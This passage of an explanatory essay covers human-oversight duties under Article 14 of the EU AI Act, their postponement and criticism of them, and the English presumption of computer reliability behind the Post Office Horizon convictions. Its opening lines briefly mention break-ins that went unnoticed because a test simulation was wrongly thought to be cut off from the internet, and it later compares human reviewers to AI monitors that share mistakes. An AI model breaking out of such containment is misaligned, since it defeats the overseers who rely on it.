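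Someone still has to check that the block works. The break-ins that led Anthropic to search 481 million transcripts happened because people believed a simulation had no internet connection. If they had tried to open a public web page from inside it before the tests began, they would probably have found out in a few seconds that it did.

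## Legal duties to oversee and to prove what a machine did

Checking a machine takes time, so people often leave it to somebody else. The law can require someone to check, or it can decide who bears the loss if nobody does. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers and users of certain AI systems to arrange human oversight. Since 2000, English criminal law has presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. That presumption helped convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices on evidence from faulty accounting software.

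### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. Some of these stand alone and help to make decisions in fields such as employment, education and migration, while others are part of products that EU safety law already covers. The company that makes the system, the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

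- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Suppose a company uses a high-risk system to rank 400 job applicants, and a recruiter oversees it and can override any ranking. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, they will miss a good applicant whom the system wrongly placed 300th, and nothing on the screen will show the mistake. To find it, the recruiter would have to read some of the lower-ranked applications too. Article 14 does not specify how many, or how much time the recruiter should have.

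The Act puts its duties on companies and public bodies, not on the recruiter personally. It calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer, and divides the work roughly as follows:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Builds in the displays and controls, or specifies measures for the deployer to take | Appoints overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
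| Logs | Makes the system record events automatically, and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls |
| Problems in use | Collects information on how the system performs after sale | Monitors the system, reports serious risks and suspends use |

Both must keep their logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The logs should help them recognise risky situations and trace what happened. As with an AI agent's log, the system produces this record about itself, so the record can leave out whatever the system's designers did not think to include.

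### Two people for one face

The strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The last paragraph of *Article 14* bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary, takes "separately" to mean that each person checks independently, so a colleague's countersignature would not be enough. The system's log must also identify the people who checked.

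Like two AI monitors, two people can make the same mistakes. They usually compare the same pair of photographs, so a close lookalike may deceive them both. If each person wrongly confirms 20 out of 100 false matches, both will confirm 4 of them when their mistakes are independent, but 12 when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. A record of where the person in question was that day would help more than a second look at the photographs.

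A second check also loses some correct matches. If two people each recognise 90% of them and their mistakes are independent, both would confirm only 81%. Losing a match may be acceptable in a search for shoplifters, but less so in a search for a missing child.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm, because it may lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

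### A postponed start

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market also have a grace period.

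Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. The lack of standards matters particularly for Article 14, because "effectively overseen" means little until someone defines how to measure it.

### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like this rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which they do badly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green compared what 41 policies expected of overseers with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggested that people accept some bad recommendations and override some good ones, and that their corrections can introduce new biases.

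Green also argues that the rules can do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and can then blame the official if the decision turns out badly. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law puts the person in that position.

Time pressure adds to the problem. Green told the *Financial Times* that "oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule" (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*), and they have many cases to review. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not give them more time for each case.

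Recent experiments from other fields mostly support Green, including Anthropic's test of whether people would reject a dangerous command and the air traffic experiment with students. Neither involved a trained official legally responsible for a decision about somebody's life, so they are better evidence about attention than about how well Article 14 will work.

Some evidence suggests that overseers can catch a machine's errors. A child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program to score the risk to children reported by phone. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information, including the call and the family's records. The recruiter with 400 applications also has other information, at least for the applications they open. Oversight therefore seems most likely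 to work when the overseer has evidence besides the machine's output and time to read it.

The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks and test their systems for accuracy before selling them, so it does not rely on the overseer alone. This answers part of Green's objection, since a bad system is less likely to reach the overseer. Green would go further and require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

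The experiment is the most useful part of this proposal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle requirements like those in Article 14. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the stop button works and that the recruiter attended a course. To find out whether the recruiter catches mistakes, the inspector could plant wrong rankings among the real ones and count how many the recruiter corrects. The Act sets no pass mark for such a test. Oversight that caught 14% of planted mistakes would be hard to call effective, but a regulator would have more trouble deciding about 70%.

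### The presumption that the computer was right

English law used to make prosecutors show that a computer had been working. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not admit a computer's statement as evidence unless somebody showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, recommended repealing this section without replacing it. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes what has happened since 2000:

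1. The prosecution presents the computer's record.
2. The court presumes that the computer was working correctly.
3. The accused may offer evidence that it might not have been.
4. If that evidence is good enough, the prosecution must prove that the computer was working.

The accused therefore doesn't have to prove a fault, only to raise a real possibility of one. This is sensible for a simple device whose mistakes are obvious. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from devices such as breath-testing machines. A driver who has drunk nothing has good reason to dispute a positive reading and can ask for another test. Someone accused on the evidence of a large accounting system may be unable to get past step 3.

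### How a software fault looked like theft

The Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system in 1999. The technology company Fujitsu ran it and kept its central records. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted the actual cash.

A fault discovered in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, caused Horizon to record one £8,000 cash transfer four times. Its records therefore showed that £32,000 had arrived when only £8,000 had, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000. A theft of £24,000 would have produced the same figure, so the shortfall alone could not show whether the cause was theft or a software fault. Counting the cash again would not have helped, because the count was correct and the error was in Horizon's records.

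Finding such a mistake meant comparing individual transactions in Fujitsu's records with what had happened at the counter. Fujitsu also kept a list of known errors. The sub-postmasters had neither the records nor the list. The Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, had to pay Fujitsu if it asked for more than a set number of detailed records. An article in Computer Weekly points out that the accused could rebut the presumption only with evidence they were unlikely to have without access to the system.

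Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* discusses the case of Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. At her trial in 2010 she blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had a computer expert but could not get all the records the expert needed. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

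Complaints from other branches could have provided some of the missing evidence. One unexplained shortfall might be due to theft or carelessness, but similar shortfalls at many branches would have suggested a software fault. Sub-postmasters later recalled the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. The makers of the Therac-25 had given hospitals the same kind of assurance.

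### Usually right, often wrong in court

Horizon handled most transactions correctly, but that does not by itself justify the presumption, because courts do not see a random sample of a computer's work.

Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and software faults create a false shortfall in one balance out of every 1,000. That makes 10 false shortfalls a month. If thefts cause another 10, half of all shortfalls are false, even though the software gets 99.9% of the balances right. These numbers are invented, but in general, the rarer theft is among sub-postmasters, the larger the share of shortfalls caused by faults, and the weaker a shortfall is as evidence of theft.

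### Whether the presumption was to blame

Some lawyers think that the Post Office's conduct, rather than the presumption, caused the wrongful convictions. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that could reasonably help it. If the Post Office had investigated properly and handed over what it and Fujitsu knew about Horizon's faults, the defence could have rebutted the presumption. The Court of Appeal's 2021 judgment supports this view, since it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose properly.

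The two explanations are compatible, though. Under the presumption, a prosecutor who discloses nothing about the computer starts with the advantage. If the Post Office had needed to prove in every disputed case that Horizon was working, missing records would have weakened its own case.

Section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters even if Parliament had kept it. Courts had allowed people who used a computer but were not computer experts to give evidence that it was working. After Parliament repealed the section, Fujitsu's standard witness statements still included similar wording, affirming that the computer had been operating properly. Such a statement is close to a self-report, because it comes from the company whose system is in dispute.

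The convictions based on Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program, may provide a better test. Branches used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. In a House of Lords debate, Lord Beamish described a faulty program that ran from corrupted floppy disks, and put the number of cases at fewer than 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The first case has reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing the appeal. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. If the court agrees and the trials relied on Capture's figures, it will be evidence that a duty to show that a computer was working is not enough when nobody tests the claim.

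### Reform in 2026

The government called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude what a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. This boundary is hard to defend in places. A breathalyser, for example, calculates its reading from a sensor's signal, as the Therac-25 did with its dose. Its exclusion may have more to do with the large number of driving prosecutions than with how the device works. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, suggested several levels of scrutiny instead, with the strictest for AI systems.

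In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69. By 10 March, Baroness Chakrabarti had replaced this with a more flexible amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Under the amendment, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

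The usual objection to changing the burden of proof is that it would cause long delays, because almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence. Baroness Kidron replied, in a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that evidence so widespread should not "remain above the law". Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, which described stricter rules in other countries. In Germany, for example, systems must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on their output. Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice in these countries had not come to a halt. The objection was weaker against the new amendment than against section 69, because the amendment would have required proof only when there was a reasonable dispute.

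Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister intended to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. On 1 May the committee that writes those rules approved a draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the Lords who took part in the debate. The committee was concerned about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working, according to its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026).

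The draft is much narrower than the amendment. It is meant to make people comply with existing conditions in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of these, in section 129, requires proof that information a person supplied to a machine was accurate, if the machine's statement depends on it. This would catch a clerk's typing error but not a fault like Dalmellington's, where the £8,000 was accurate and the software counted it four times.

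The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), omitted even these provisions. The rules mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the part on hearsay evidence, where the committee had planned to put the provisions. The presumption also remained in force. Kidron had called the planned rule change a "quick fix" and asked for a fuller review of the presumption later.

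### A duty to watch and a burden of proof

Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to work before a decision does harm, while the presumption matters after somebody has been accused. Under the Act, the deployer appoints an overseer to find mistakes, who should have training, authority and some means of understanding the system. The presumption left that task to sub-postmasters, who had the strongest reason to look for a fault but the least access to the evidence.

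Neither arrangement guarantees a good check. The sub-postmasters had every incentive to check but did not have the records. An overseer may have the records but no time or incentive to read them. If the recruiter wrongly rejects somebody, for example, the applicant bears most of the loss and may never learn of the mistake.

Logging alone would not have solved this, because Horizon already kept detailed records. The AI Act's logging rules do not give people access to the logs behind decisions that affect them, although the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Misra's trial began more than two years after auditors visited her branch, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left to disclose.

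A fairer rule would put the burden on whoever controls the records. Once the accused has given a plausible reason to doubt a computer's output, the prosecution would have to produce the relevant logs and known faults, or stop relying on that output. The accused would not need to identify a particular fault. In a case like Dalmellington's, it would be enough to say that only one £8,000 transfer had arrived and ask for the records of the other three.
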